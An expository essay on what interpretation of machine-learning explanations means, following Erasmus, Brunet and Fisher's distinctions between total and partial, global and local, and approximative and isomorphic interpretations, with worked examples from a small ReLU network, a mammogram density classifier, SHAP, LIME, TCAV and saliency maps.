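# Kinds of interpretation in machine learning: total or partial, global or local, approximative or isomorphic

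## What does it mean to interpret an explanation of a network?

Interpretability research in machine learning aims to make trained models understandable to people. Much of it concerns neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Even the people who build these networks struggle to follow how they reach an answer. Hospitals now use networks to grade medical scans, so doctors and patients also have reason to ask why a network gave a particular answer.

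Some researchers use "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, while others distinguish between them but disagree on how. To end this confusion, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) define interpretation in *What is Interpretability?* as something a person does to an explanation to get another explanation that is easier to understand. So there must be an explanation of the network before there is anything to interpret.

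### A network as a function

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. It is made up of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients called weights, adds up the products (often with a constant called the bias) and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) defines a ReLU network as one that alternates weighted sums with rectifiers and ends with a weighted sum, which is the output.

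During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, example after example, until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. The rectifiers let the network's graph bend. Without them, the stack of weighted sums would reduce to one weighted sum, and with a single input its graph would be a straight line.

The absolute value function, which strips a number of its minus sign, needs just one bend. A network with two units can compute it:

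h(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The positive unit receives x with weight 1, the negative unit receives x with weight −1, and the output adds the two results, each with weight 1. There are no biases, so these four weights describe the whole network. If the input is −3, the positive unit returns 0 and the negative unit returns 3, so the output is 3. If the input is 5, the positive unit returns 5 and the negative unit returns 0, so the output is 5. In general, one unit returns the size of the input and the other returns zero, so h(x) = |x|. Changing the sign of the negative unit's output weight gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, an identity that *A Hand-Checkable Proof* uses to carry a number through a layer unchanged.

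Erasmus and colleagues also use a network that has learned the absolute value as an example, but they treat it only as a function and do not describe its units. Training produced the two-unit design in an experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of papers on the insides of networks. Researchers trained a network with six hidden units to return the absolute values of three inputs, and it ended up with one positive and one negative unit for each input, apart from differences in weight scaling that do not affect the output. But when they gave a network of forty units a hundred inputs, and made those inputs rare enough (nearly all of them zero at any one time), units began to handle several inputs at once.

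### The parts of an explanation

Philosophers have argued about scientific explanation since antiquity, and the modern debate goes back to a 1948 paper by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. Erasmus and colleagues take from that debate a structure of three parts. The explanandum is what the explanation explains. The explanans is what does the explaining. The process of explanation links the explanans to the explanandum. For the small network, the explanandum might be the fact that the output was 3, and a full explanation of it runs:

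1. The network outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
2. ReLU(t) = max(t, 0).
3. The input was −3.
4. Therefore the output was max(−3, 0) + max(3, 0) = 0 + 3 = 3.

Lines 1 to 3 are the explanans, and the process is deduction, here a little arithmetic.

This explanation fits the oldest of the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues use, the deductive-nomological one ("nomological" means, roughly, "lawful"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, a description of what is being explained must follow by valid deduction from true premises, and at least one premise must be a law that the deduction needs. For example, an astronomer can explain the future position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws and the present positions, velocities and masses of Mars and the sun. In the small network, the rule that turns inputs into outputs takes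 the place of Newton's laws.

Hempel added the inductive-statistical account for cases where the law gives only a probability. A patient with a streptococcus infection takes penicillin and recovers. If most such patients who take penicillin recover, that statistical law and the fact that this patient took it explain the recovery by making it probable, though not certain.

On Wesley Salmon's 1984 causal-mechanical account, an explanation consists of the causal processes that lead to an event and the points where they interact. To explain where two billiard balls end up, we trace each ball's path to the collision and describe how the collision changed both. For the small network, we would trace the signal from the input along two routes, one through each unit, to the point where the output adds them.

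The new mechanist account is a family of views from the turn of this century, in which an explanation describes parts and their activities, organised so that together they are responsible for the phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, with ribosomes and messenger RNA as the parts and binding and translocation among the activities. In the small network, the parts are the units, and their activities are rectifying and adding.

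Erasmus and colleagues leave out some theories of explanation, including James Woodward's. Woodward holds that a successful explanation shows how the outcome would have differed had something else been different. Erasmus and colleagues grant that this is useful for questions about AI, but they object that Woodward also wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying" than the older accounts demand. They want to put the standard of satisfaction elsewhere in their account, not in the definition of explanation.

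### An explanation that helps nobody

Their main case is a network that grades breast density. Dense tissue raises the risk of breast cancer and can also hide a tumour on a mammogram, yet radiologists judge density by eye and often disagree. A team from MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained a network to assign the four standard grades: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. They drew on 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women, taken between 2009 and 2011, and used 41,479 of the images for training. The test set held 8,677, according to *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, the abstract of the team's own study. (Erasmus and colleagues print 8,977, presumably a slip.)

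On the test images, the network agreed with the original radiologist's grade 77% of the time across the four grades, and 87% of the time on whether the tissue was dense. In the clinic, agreement rose to 90% and 94%. According to MIT News' *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*, the network graded each scan before a radiologist opened it, and the radiologist saw that grade and accepted or rejected it. RSNA's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density* reports that radiologists accepted 10,149 of 10,763 grades. Agreement may have been higher in the clinic partly because people who have already seen an answer are more inclined to agree with it.

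Two other results help estimate the size of the effect. The team also had five radiologists grade 500 test images without seeing the network's grades. On the kappa scale, where 1 means perfect agreement, the network scored 0.78 against their consensus, while *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk*, a review of such systems, lists 0.67 for the test set and 0.85 for the clinic. The network therefore agreed with these independent experts more than it agreed with radiologists in the original test, but less than in the clinic. Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density*, compared 85,124 mammograms taken at three sites before and after two of the sites adopted the network. The odds that a mammogram received a dense grade fell by 7% and 19% at the two sites that used it and rose by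 13% at the site that did not. So the network probably shifted the radiologists' grades. It is harder to say whether it shifted them towards the truth, because nobody has an independent measure of density that settles the matter.

The network is a ResNet-18, a standard design for classifying images. Seventeen of its eighteen layers are convolutional, sliding small grids of weights across the image, and the last layer connects every unit to every output. The network takes a mammogram as a list of pixel values and computes one score per grade. The image gets the grade with the highest score.

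Erasmus and colleagues argue that all four accounts apply to this system. A deductive-nomological explanation of why image I received the grade "heterogeneous" lists every weight, the connections between the layers and the pixel values of I, adds the rule that the network assigns the most probable class, and deduces the grade. An inductive-statistical explanation instead covers the network's accuracy, and cites the training procedure and the data. (An explanation of the 94% in the clinic would also have to mention that radiologists saw the grade first, which is a fact about the hospital rather than the network.) A causal-mechanical explanation follows the signals from layer to layer. A new mechanist explanation describes the units and what they do, at a level the explainer chooses, from the bare input and output down to the circuits of the computer chip. Erasmus and colleagues would stop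 at the units and layers unless some feature of the grading depended on the hardware.

The deductive explanation is complete but enormous. The standard version of the design in PyTorch, a software library, has 11,689,512 adjustable numbers and sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. A version with four outputs would have about 11.2 million. Reading them at one per second, without sleep, would take a little over four months. Deducing the output "heterogeneous" for one modest-sized image would then require 1.81 billion arithmetic operations, by PyTorch's count, which would take about 57 years at the same pace.

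This explanation is complete and every step is valid. But a radiologist deciding whether to accept the grade could not learn from it whether the result depended on the white strands of fibrous tissue or on a label at the edge of the film. The engineer who trained the network could read the notation but would understand little more. An explanation of the same form for the absolute value network fits on four lines, and most people who know some school algebra can follow it.

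### Why explanation and understanding come apart

Erasmus and colleagues argue that the mammogram network is no less explainable than the small one, though many people would conclude otherwise. They hold that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable, and they call this the indefeasibility of explanation. If a result follows by deduction from a law L and some observations, it also follows from those observations and a hundred narrower laws that jointly entail L. The deduction is longer, but it is still a deductive-nomological explanation. Mechanistic and causal explanations likewise remain explanations of the same kind when they include more parts or interactions.

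We can replace the positive unit in the small network with a thousand copies of itself, each passing on a thousandth of its result, and do the same with the negative unit. The outputs do not change for any input, but the network now has 4,000 weights instead of four, so an explanation that goes through them one by one is a thousand times as long. It explains the output 3 exactly as well as the short one did, but it is much harder to read.

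The argument is less secure for statistical explanations. Further facts can lower the probability of the thing explained, and Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation is then less successful but still an explanation. On Hempel's terms, that is too generous. If penicillin gave a patient less than an even chance of recovery, taking it would not explain the recovery at all. This problem does not affect the deductive explanation of a single grade, which matters most for the rest of their theory.

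They argue that complexity leaves explanation intact but damages understanding. They draw on recent philosophers of understanding, who mostly agree that to understand something a person must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone. These philosophers disagree about the further condition, but all of them hold that understanding depends partly on the person. Michael Strevens describes a psychological state of grasping a correct explanation, and Kareem Khalifa a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge. Henk de Regt requires an intelligible theory, and counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

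De Regt's test separates the two networks. Someone who has seen that one unit handles the positive inputs and the other the negative ones can tell, without working through any weights, that the input −7 will give 7 and that the graph is a V. Nobody can do anything comparable with a list of eleven million weights. The test also shows why an explanation can be understandable to one person and not to another. An engineer may understand one that a radiologist does not, or the reverse if it concerns tissue. So a person can have an explanation without understanding it, as is normal when learning, but cannot understand something without an explanation of it.

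Making this separation means taking a side in an old dispute. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts that Bas van Fraassen was dissatisfied with Salmon's theory and those before it, and proposed a pragmatic view in which context and audience help determine what counts as an explanation. Much of the work on explainable AI takes a similar view. For example, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to the understanding of an explanandum by someone who represents a particular group and has a particular context and goal. Under this definition, the list of weights is not an explanation for a radiologist.

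Erasmus and colleagues reply that the pragmatists keep the three-part structure and add to it, so a pragmatist could adapt their theory of interpretation by extending it. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement smaller than it looks. Both sides agree that the radiologist has a correct but useless list and needs something else. They disagree about whether the list counts as an explanation, which some philosophers, including Andrés Páez, deny for opaque systems in general.

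The choice of words still matters because of an argument that was common when Erasmus and colleagues wrote. It held that accurate medical networks have to be complex, that complex networks are less explainable, and that nobody can assess the trustworthiness of a system that nobody can explain, so greater accuracy makes a system harder to trust. Erasmus and colleagues reject the second step. In their view, complexity may make a network harder to understand, but it does not make it less explainable. They acknowledge that this leaves clinicians with a difficulty, since they think the problem was always one of understanding the explanations already available. But their view does suggest that, instead of building simpler and perhaps weaker networks, researchers could keep the network and work on the explanation.

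### Interpretation as a relation between two explanations

People ask for an interpretation when they do not understand an explanation, and Erasmus and colleagues base their definition on this everyday request. Interpretation starts from one explanation, the interpretandum, and ends with another, the interpretans, which is meant to be easier to understand. The process of interpretation shows how the new explanation relates to the old one. Each explanation has its own explanans, process and explanandum, and interpretation can change any of these.

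Take the four-line explanation of why the small network returned 3. It mentions rectifiers, weights and a sum, and a reader who has never met a rectifier may want something plainer. Here is a second explanation:

1. The network outputs the distance of its input from zero.
2. The input was −3.
3. Therefore the output was 3.

This is the interpretans. The process of interpretation is the argument that justifies replacing one explanation with the other. If x is zero or more, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so the sum is x. If x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so the sum is −x. In both cases the sum is the distance of x from zero. Without this argument, the reader would have two explanations and no reason to think that the plain one had anything to do with the network. Erasmus and colleagues also argue that two explanations must stand in some special relationship if understanding one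 is to help a person understand the other better.

The first explanation of the mammogram network is the list of weights and pixel values. A more useful one might cover a single patient's image and include only the pixels that contributed most to the grade. Many techniques that engineers describe as "explaining" a network do something like this, and under Erasmus and colleagues' definition they are methods of interpretation.

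Interpretability is the ability to provide an interpretation. The word "interpretable" therefore applies first to explanations, and calling a network interpretable is shorthand for saying that someone can interpret an explanation that involves it. An explanation that its user already understands is trivially interpretable, since it can serve as its own interpretation. An explanation can also be interpretable even if nobody understands it yet, because the better explanation has not been found. This departs from ordinary usage in machine learning. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, for instance, wrote in 2016 that explanations must be interpretable, by which they meant that explanations must give the user qualitative understanding.

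Interpretability also depends on the person. The plain account of the small network is an improvement only for a reader to whom "distance from zero" means something, and a hardware engineer who works with rectifiers might have preferred the first version. Erasmus and colleagues accept the consequence that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding which features of an explanation produce understanding. Their theory does not decide this, which is a question for experiments on human comprehension. Their definition also requires an interpretation to aim at greater understanding but not to achieve it, so a failed attempt still seems to count as a bad interpretation.

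*A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* defines interpretability as the capability of giving something a meaning through a translation that preserves its validity. The idea comes from mathematical logic, where one theory can be translated into another so that every theorem of the original remains valid. This definition, like that of Erasmus and colleagues, makes interpretation a passage from one thing to another, but its condition is stricter. Read literally, it would rule out a simple model that matches the network only roughly, which Erasmus and colleagues allow. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) shares their view that interpretability is relative to a user and treats it as a matter of degree. It counts a model as completely interpretable to a user only if, roughly, the user's own inferences agree with the model's for every possible input.

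The field shows no sign of converging on what "interpretation" and "explanation" mean. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes them differently, defining interpretation as the private sense that a recipient makes of information and explanation as an exchange between people. A systematic review from the same year, *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, found no clear consensus on either term and noted that researchers often use them interchangeably. *What is Interpretability?* has therefore not succeeded in reforming the vocabulary, but its definition is useful for asking what any method started from, what it ended with and what connects the two.

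Erasmus and colleagues classify the answers by three distinctions. An interpretation is total if it changes the explanans, the process and the explanandum, and partial if it keeps at least the explanandum, as the plain account of the output 3 does. It is local if it explains only part of what the original explanation covered, such as the network's outputs for positive inputs, and global if it explains all of it. It is approximative if it replaces the network with a model whose outputs are close to the network's, and isomorphic if it replaces the network with an equivalent model in a more familiar form.

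## What changes in a total interpretation, and what stays fixed in a partial one?

The plain account of why the small network returned 3 is a partial interpretation because it still explains the output 3. A total interpretation would also have changed what is explained.

### The same output with different reasons

People who ask for an interpretation usually want a partial one, at least at first. A complete explanation of why a bank refused a loan would list the weights of the bank's model and the applicant's data. An applicant who doesn't understand that explanation still wants to know why the bank refused the loan, and software often offers a short list of the features that counted most instead. SHAP, a popular method for making such lists, credits each feature with its average effect on the model's score when it is added to different combinations of the other features. It fills in the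 missing features from a sample of other people's data, called the background.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies SHAP twice to a model's confident decision to refuse a loan to an applicant called Alice. One run listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. The other listed savings, checking account status and credit history. The model and Alice's data were the same both times, and only the random sampling inside SHAP differed.

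Both lists are partial interpretations of one refusal, but at most one can be right about the top three, because the exact scores are unique once the background records are chosen. Computing those scores for the 16 features in this dataset would require going through 32,768 combinations per feature, so the software estimates them from at most 1,024 combinations and 100 background records. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible results.

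Choosing a different background, however, changes what the scores measure. Suppose the small network receives −3 and the background consists of zeros. The average background output is 0, so the input gets a credit of +3. If the background consists of 5 and −5, the average output is 5 and the same input gets −2. Both credits are correct, but the first explains why the output was 3 rather than 0, and the second explains why it was 3 rather than 5. So an interpretation that seems to change only the explanans can also change the explanandum. Some users condense the background into a few clusters to make the results more stable. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduces variation between runs but can produce scores far from those for the full training data.

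Different methods also disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees judged conflict by which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost none compared the scores, since different methods measure different things. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, the participant either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict. A partial interpretation can therefore be wrong even when it addresses the right question.

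### The same premises with a shorter argument

A partial interpretation can also keep the premises and conclusion of an explanation and change only the argument between them. Take the enlarged version of the small network, with a thousand copies of each unit and 4,000 weights. For the input −3, the long deduction works out all 2,000 units and adds up their contributions. A shorter one uses the fact that the thousand positive copies all return 0 and the thousand negative copies each contribute 3/1,000, which makes 3. The reader still has 4,000 weights to look at, though, and the shortcut works only because the copies are identical. If only the argument were improved for the mammogram network, the reader would still have to start from eleven million numbers.

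For Erasmus and colleagues, an interpretation of a proof of the four colour theorem would keep the premises and the theorem and find a simpler or more succinct deduction. The theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Mathematicians have proved it by supposing that some map needs five colours and considering the smallest such map. They list small arrangements of regions, then show that this map must contain at least one of them and that a map containing any of them cannot be a smallest counterexample. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken needed 1,482 arrangements and a computer to check them, and in the 1990s another team reduced the list to 633. Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, then rewrote the argument in about 60,000 lines so that a program called Coq could check every step.

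Making an argument shorter is only one way to improve it, as the latest proof shows. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use 8,202 arrangements, about thirteen times as many as the shortest list, but their proof gives a faster way to colour maps. Their method colours a map of n regions in roughly n log n steps, while the best earlier method needed about n². For a million regions, ignoring constant factors, that is some 20 million steps instead of a trillion. They state that the earlier proofs could not have led to such a method. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), the work also uncovered structure in parts of maps that earlier provers had ignored. A specialist may well understand the theorem better after reading the longer proof. Carsten Thomassen, one of its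 authors, still wants a proof that needs no computer.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to shorten machine-written proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. Lean rejects any shortened version that no longer proves the original statement, so the conclusion stays the same. On 194 proofs of competition problems, the average length fell from 334 tokens (the paper's unit of proof length) to 75. One longer proof went from 1,097 tokens to 76. The short versions may not be clearer to people, because one powerful automatic command can replace ten steps that a reader could have followed.

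With networks, it is harder to shorten the argument and keep the conclusion. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) presents proofs that guarantee a minimum level of performance for each of 151 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Proofs that used less knowledge of a network's inner workings tended to be longer, but the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. A weaker guarantee is a different conclusion, so a proof shortened in this way is not a new argument for the same explanandum.

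### Which combinations have a name?

Each of the three parts can stay the same or change, which gives eight combinations.

| Explanans | Process | Explanandum | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | trivial (the explanation interprets itself) |
| new | same | same | partial |
| same | new | same | partial |
| new | new | same | partial |
| same | same | new | none |
| new | same | new | none |
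| same | new | new | none |
| new | new | new | total |

The importance of the three unnamed rows depends on what counts as a new process, and Erasmus and colleagues use "process" in two ways. When they sort the accounts of explanation, the processes are broad kinds: deduction, induction and the depiction of a mechanism. In that sense, a shorter proof of the four colour theorem would not change the process, since it would still be a deduction. The example works only if "process" means the particular argument.

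If an argument's identity depends on its premises and conclusion, changing either one produces a new argument. The process therefore changes whenever the explanans or the explanandum does, and the only remaining combination without a name has the same explanans, a new process and a new explanandum. For example, the premises that explained the output 3 also imply that the output is not negative, because neither rectifier can return a negative number. This interpretation is not partial, because it explains something else, and it is not total, because its premises are the same.

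The simplest repair is to call an interpretation total whenever the explanandum changes. Erasmus and colleagues seem to assume something like this. They present total interpretation as the option left when partial interpretation fails, and they discuss the problem of having two explananda only for total interpretation.

### When the explanandum changes

Their example of a total interpretation is a substitution. Suppose an explanation drawn from a medical network mentions a variable v throughout and concludes that v is relevant to how the network classifies breast tissue. A reader who does not know what v is learns little from this. Someone then checks how the system was set up and finds that v stands for "radiologically white tissue", tissue that looks white on an X-ray. Replacing v with these words everywhere changes the premises, the argument and the conclusion. The conclusion is now that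 white tissue is relevant to the classification.

In the simplest case of total interpretation, v is just a name for white tissue, so the old and new conclusions state the same fact and are linked by a definition. The link can also be an assumption about the world. Suppose the small network's input is how many minutes the first clock is ahead of the second. "The input was −3, so the output was 3" then becomes "the first clock was three minutes behind, so the clocks were three minutes apart". If someone has wired up the clocks wrongly, the original explanation is still correct, but the new one is false.

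*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary spam filter to show how hard it can be to find the link. If the filter uses a single bit that is 1 exactly when an email contains the word "money", the translation is trivial. The filter might instead use a number computed from the whole email that rises and falls with the presence of "money", and nobody would know this without investigating. Or the number might match no word that people use to describe emails, in which case no translation exists.

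Once the explanandum changes, it is unclear why understanding the new explanation should help with the old one. A special relationship has to connect the two, and Erasmus and colleagues propose two candidates, approximation and isomorphism. Either would give some reason to expect the new explanation to help us understand the original.

Approximation and isomorphism relate one computation to another, so a user who does not know what the spam filter's numbers stand for also needs an explanation that connects them to the world. Renftle and colleagues separate approximating a model with a simpler one from translating its attributes into terms people know, and they point out that a simpler model need not be any more meaningful. For example, a one-line formula can match the filter perfectly and still be about a number that means nothing to anyone.

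### Whiteness and density

Erasmus and colleagues also suggest that, given some justification, an explanation of a network's grades in terms of tissue density could replace one in terms of whiteness, in the hope that density means more to the reader. This is reasonable, since dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and fat looks dark. But whiteness and density are not isomorphic, because tumours, calcium deposits, implants and the markers that technicians place on the image can also look white.

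Approximation is more promising, since the white share and the dense share of the breast may be close in most images. But the two can still differ widely for one patient. Suppose a network grades an image as dense when more than half of the breast looks white. In one woman's image, dense tissue covers 40% of the area and an implant brings the white share to 60%, so the network grades it as dense. The explanation "60% of the area is white" is true, and a doctor who reads it can look at the image, see the implant and reject the grade. The explanation "60% of the area is dense tissue" is false, but it sounds like a good reason for the grade.

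So the substitution misleads the doctor when something other than dense tissue makes the image white, and the network is also likely to be wrong in these cases. Describing the network's reasons in terms of density assumes that it detected density as it was supposed to, which is often what the doctor wants to check. Erasmus and colleagues require a justification for the substitution, and they accept that similarity between two phenomena does not guarantee any understanding. Their example suggests that the justification has to hold for the case at hand, and that a good match over many images is not enough.

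### Describing a classifier in a doctor's terms

One method for this kind of translation that Renftle and colleagues cite is TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. The user collects images that show some concept, such as stripes, and images that do not. A program records how the units in one layer of the network respond to each group, and finds the direction that leads from the responses without stripes to those with them. It then calculates, for each of many pictures of zebras, whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for "zebra". The result is the share of pictures whose score would rise.

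For the mammogram network, a radiologist might supply images with and without fibrous strands and learn that a step towards "strands" raises the score for "dense" in, say, 90 of 100 images. This interpretation is total on either reading of "process". The explanandum has changed from one grade to a tendency across a hundred images, the explanans from a list of weights to a direction fitted to examples, and the argument from deduction to induction. The link back to the network now depends on the examples, so if all the images with strands came from one hospital's machine, the direction might represent that machine instead of the strands.

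Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that this change of explanandum is a problem for the whole theory. He objects that the four accounts of explanation Erasmus and colleagues rely on explain individual events, while a trained model covers endlessly many inputs and is more like a law of nature. The objection has force against the deductive account, because Hempel and Oppenheim left the explanation of laws unsolved. It has less force against the new mechanist account, because biologists use mechanisms to explain how protein synthesis works in general. Even so, someone who moves from explaining one grade to explaining a general tendency may need a different account of explanation as well as a different explanation.

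A radiologist who wants to know why the network graded a patient's image as dense can use a partial interpretation as an answer and test it, for instance by covering the tissue it picks out and running the network again. The result about strands addresses a related question, which is what tends to raise the score for "dense". To apply it to this patient, the radiologist also needs evidence that the direction represents strands and that the patient's image is among the 90 rather than the 10.

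## What does a local interpretation tell us that a global one does not?

Erasmus and colleagues distinguish global interpretations from local ones by how much of a network's behaviour they cover. For example, a tendency across a hundred mammograms covers more than one patient's grade does. Suppose explanation E has explanandum D, and explanation E′ has explanandum D′. Then E′ is local relative to E if and only if D′ is a subset of D.

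### A smaller explanandum

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as G × m₁ × m₂ / r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Together with the masses and distances of the eight planets, it explains 28 forces, one for each pair. Someone interested only in the Earth needs just the seven pairs that include it. The Earth's mass is the same in all seven, so the force can be written as k × m / r², where k is G times the Earth's mass and m is the other planet's mass. Erasmus and colleagues call this the Earthly Law of Gravitation. Their law holds only if what they call the "gravitational constant on earth" already includes the Earth's mass, which they do not mention. The seven forces are a subset of the 28, so the Earthly explanation is local relative to Newton's.

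Their other example is the network that computes the absolute value. The full explanation uses h(x) = |x| and covers the outputs for inputs such as −1 and 1. To explain only the outputs for positive inputs, we can use f(x) = x instead. This amounts to ignoring the negative unit, which returns zero for every positive input. The new explanation is exact, but its premises must include the restriction to positive inputs, because for the input −1, f(x) = x would give −1, while the network returns 1.

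An accurate global explanation implies the local one, as Newton's law of gravitation implies the simpler law for objects near Earth's surface, so the local explanation adds no facts. But it is shorter, with one mass fewer to look up or one unit fewer to follow. In a network with eleven million weights, this may determine whether anyone can follow the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation faithful to a model everywhere would also be faithful near each input, but that it is hard to find one for a complex model that people can still understand.

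On this definition, "local" is a relative term. Explaining the outputs for positive inputs is local relative to explaining the whole function, and explaining the output for 1 is local relative to both. The inputs need not be close together. The outputs for −3, 2 and 700 form a subset, as do the grades of all mammograms from one hospital. Every set is a subset of itself, so the definition needs "proper subset" to distinguish local interpretations from global ones.

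Machine learning researchers usually mean something narrower by "local". Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, call an interpretation local if it covers a single observation or a part of the input space. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, use the term for explaining a single prediction, such as why a model diagnosed one person with Alzheimer's disease. They note that local methods are more common in medical imaging, and that global interpretability is very hard to achieve because it has to relate all of a model's predictions to one another.

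In practice, methods for explaining one prediction also examine what the model does with similar inputs, which creates a problem for the subset definition. If a radiologist starts from the explanation of one grade, D contains only that grade. A method that describes how the grade would change if the pixels changed also covers the outputs for altered images, which are not in D. Its explanandum is larger than the original one, so the definition does not count the result as local. The same result would be local if the radiologist had started from an explanation of everything the network does.

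### LIME and the size of the neighbourhood

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the best-known methods of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. To explain why a network gave a photograph a certain label, LIME takes these steps:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
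2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its score for the label.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Choose a small number of patches, ten in the paper's example, and fit a weighted sum of their presence or absence to the scores, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

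The coefficients of this sum are the explanation. A large positive coefficient means that the score tends to fall when the program greys out the patch. For a text, the program deletes words instead.

The absolute value network has just one input, so the method has no inputs to select and only fits a straight line near the input value being explained. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose we explain the output for x = 1 by sampling evenly from a window around it and weighting all samples equally. The window from 0.5 to 1.5 lies to the right of the bend, so the line is y = x and fits perfectly. The window from −1 to 3 crosses the bend. The average input there is 1, the average output is 1.25, the covariance of input and output is 11/12, and the variance of the input is 4/3. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.6875. A least-squares line always passes through the averages,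 so it predicts 1.25 for x = 1, where the network returns 1.

| Window | Slope | Line's value at x = 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 to 3 | 0.6875 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| −4 to 6 | 0.296 | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| −2 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the line accounts for. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. Such an estimate would be a clear warning in the last two rows but not in the second, where an R² of 0.82 looks respectable even though the slope is almost a third too low and the predicted output is a quarter too high. The last window is centred on 0 instead of 1. Its line happens to give the right output for x = 1, but its slope of zero suggests that the input has no effect. Someone explaining the output for 0 would get that slope from any window centred on 0, although moving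 the input in either direction raises the output.

Nothing in the network determines how wide the window should be. A wider window covers more inputs but describes them less accurately. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) makes the same point by treating a local explanation as a pair, a region around the input and a simple model that should match the original inside it. If the region contains only the input itself, the match is perfect but the explanation is worthless. If it contains every possible input, the simple model has to replace the original entirely.

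### Saliency maps

A saliency map uses the smallest possible window. For each pixel of an image, a program calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The map shows the pixels with the largest gradients as the brightest. For the absolute value network, the gradient is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −3. It has no gradient at 0 because its graph has a corner there.

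The gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which is different from how much the pixel contributes to it. For example, if a score is twice a pixel's brightness and the pixel is black, the gradient is 2 but the pixel adds nothing to the score.

Gradients can vary sharply between nearly identical images, so SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input. In the window from −1 to 3, three quarters of the inputs have a gradient of 1 and one quarter have a gradient of −1, so the average is 0.5. The fitted line in the same window had a slope of 0.6875. Both numbers are correct summaries of the network's behavior there, but a user who sees only one would not know that the other exists.

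### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP, which the loan example used, does not fit a line in a window. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took its formula from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others have background values. With n features, the credit for feature i is

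φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. Each bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set, and the factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which features could join.

Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂, with the input (2, 3) and a background of zeros. The output is 6 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, because an absent feature is set to 0. If x₁ joins first, it adds 0, and if it joins second, it adds 6, so its credit is the average, 3. The same holds for x₂, and the two credits add up to 6.

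Lundberg and Lee show that no other way of dividing the credit satisfies three conditions. The credits and the background output must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get no credit. And a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every combination as before.

Those conditions leave out how the output would change if the input changed. At (1, 6), the output is again 6 and the credits are 3 and 3, but adding 1 to the first feature would now raise the output by 6, while adding 1 to the second would raise it by 1.

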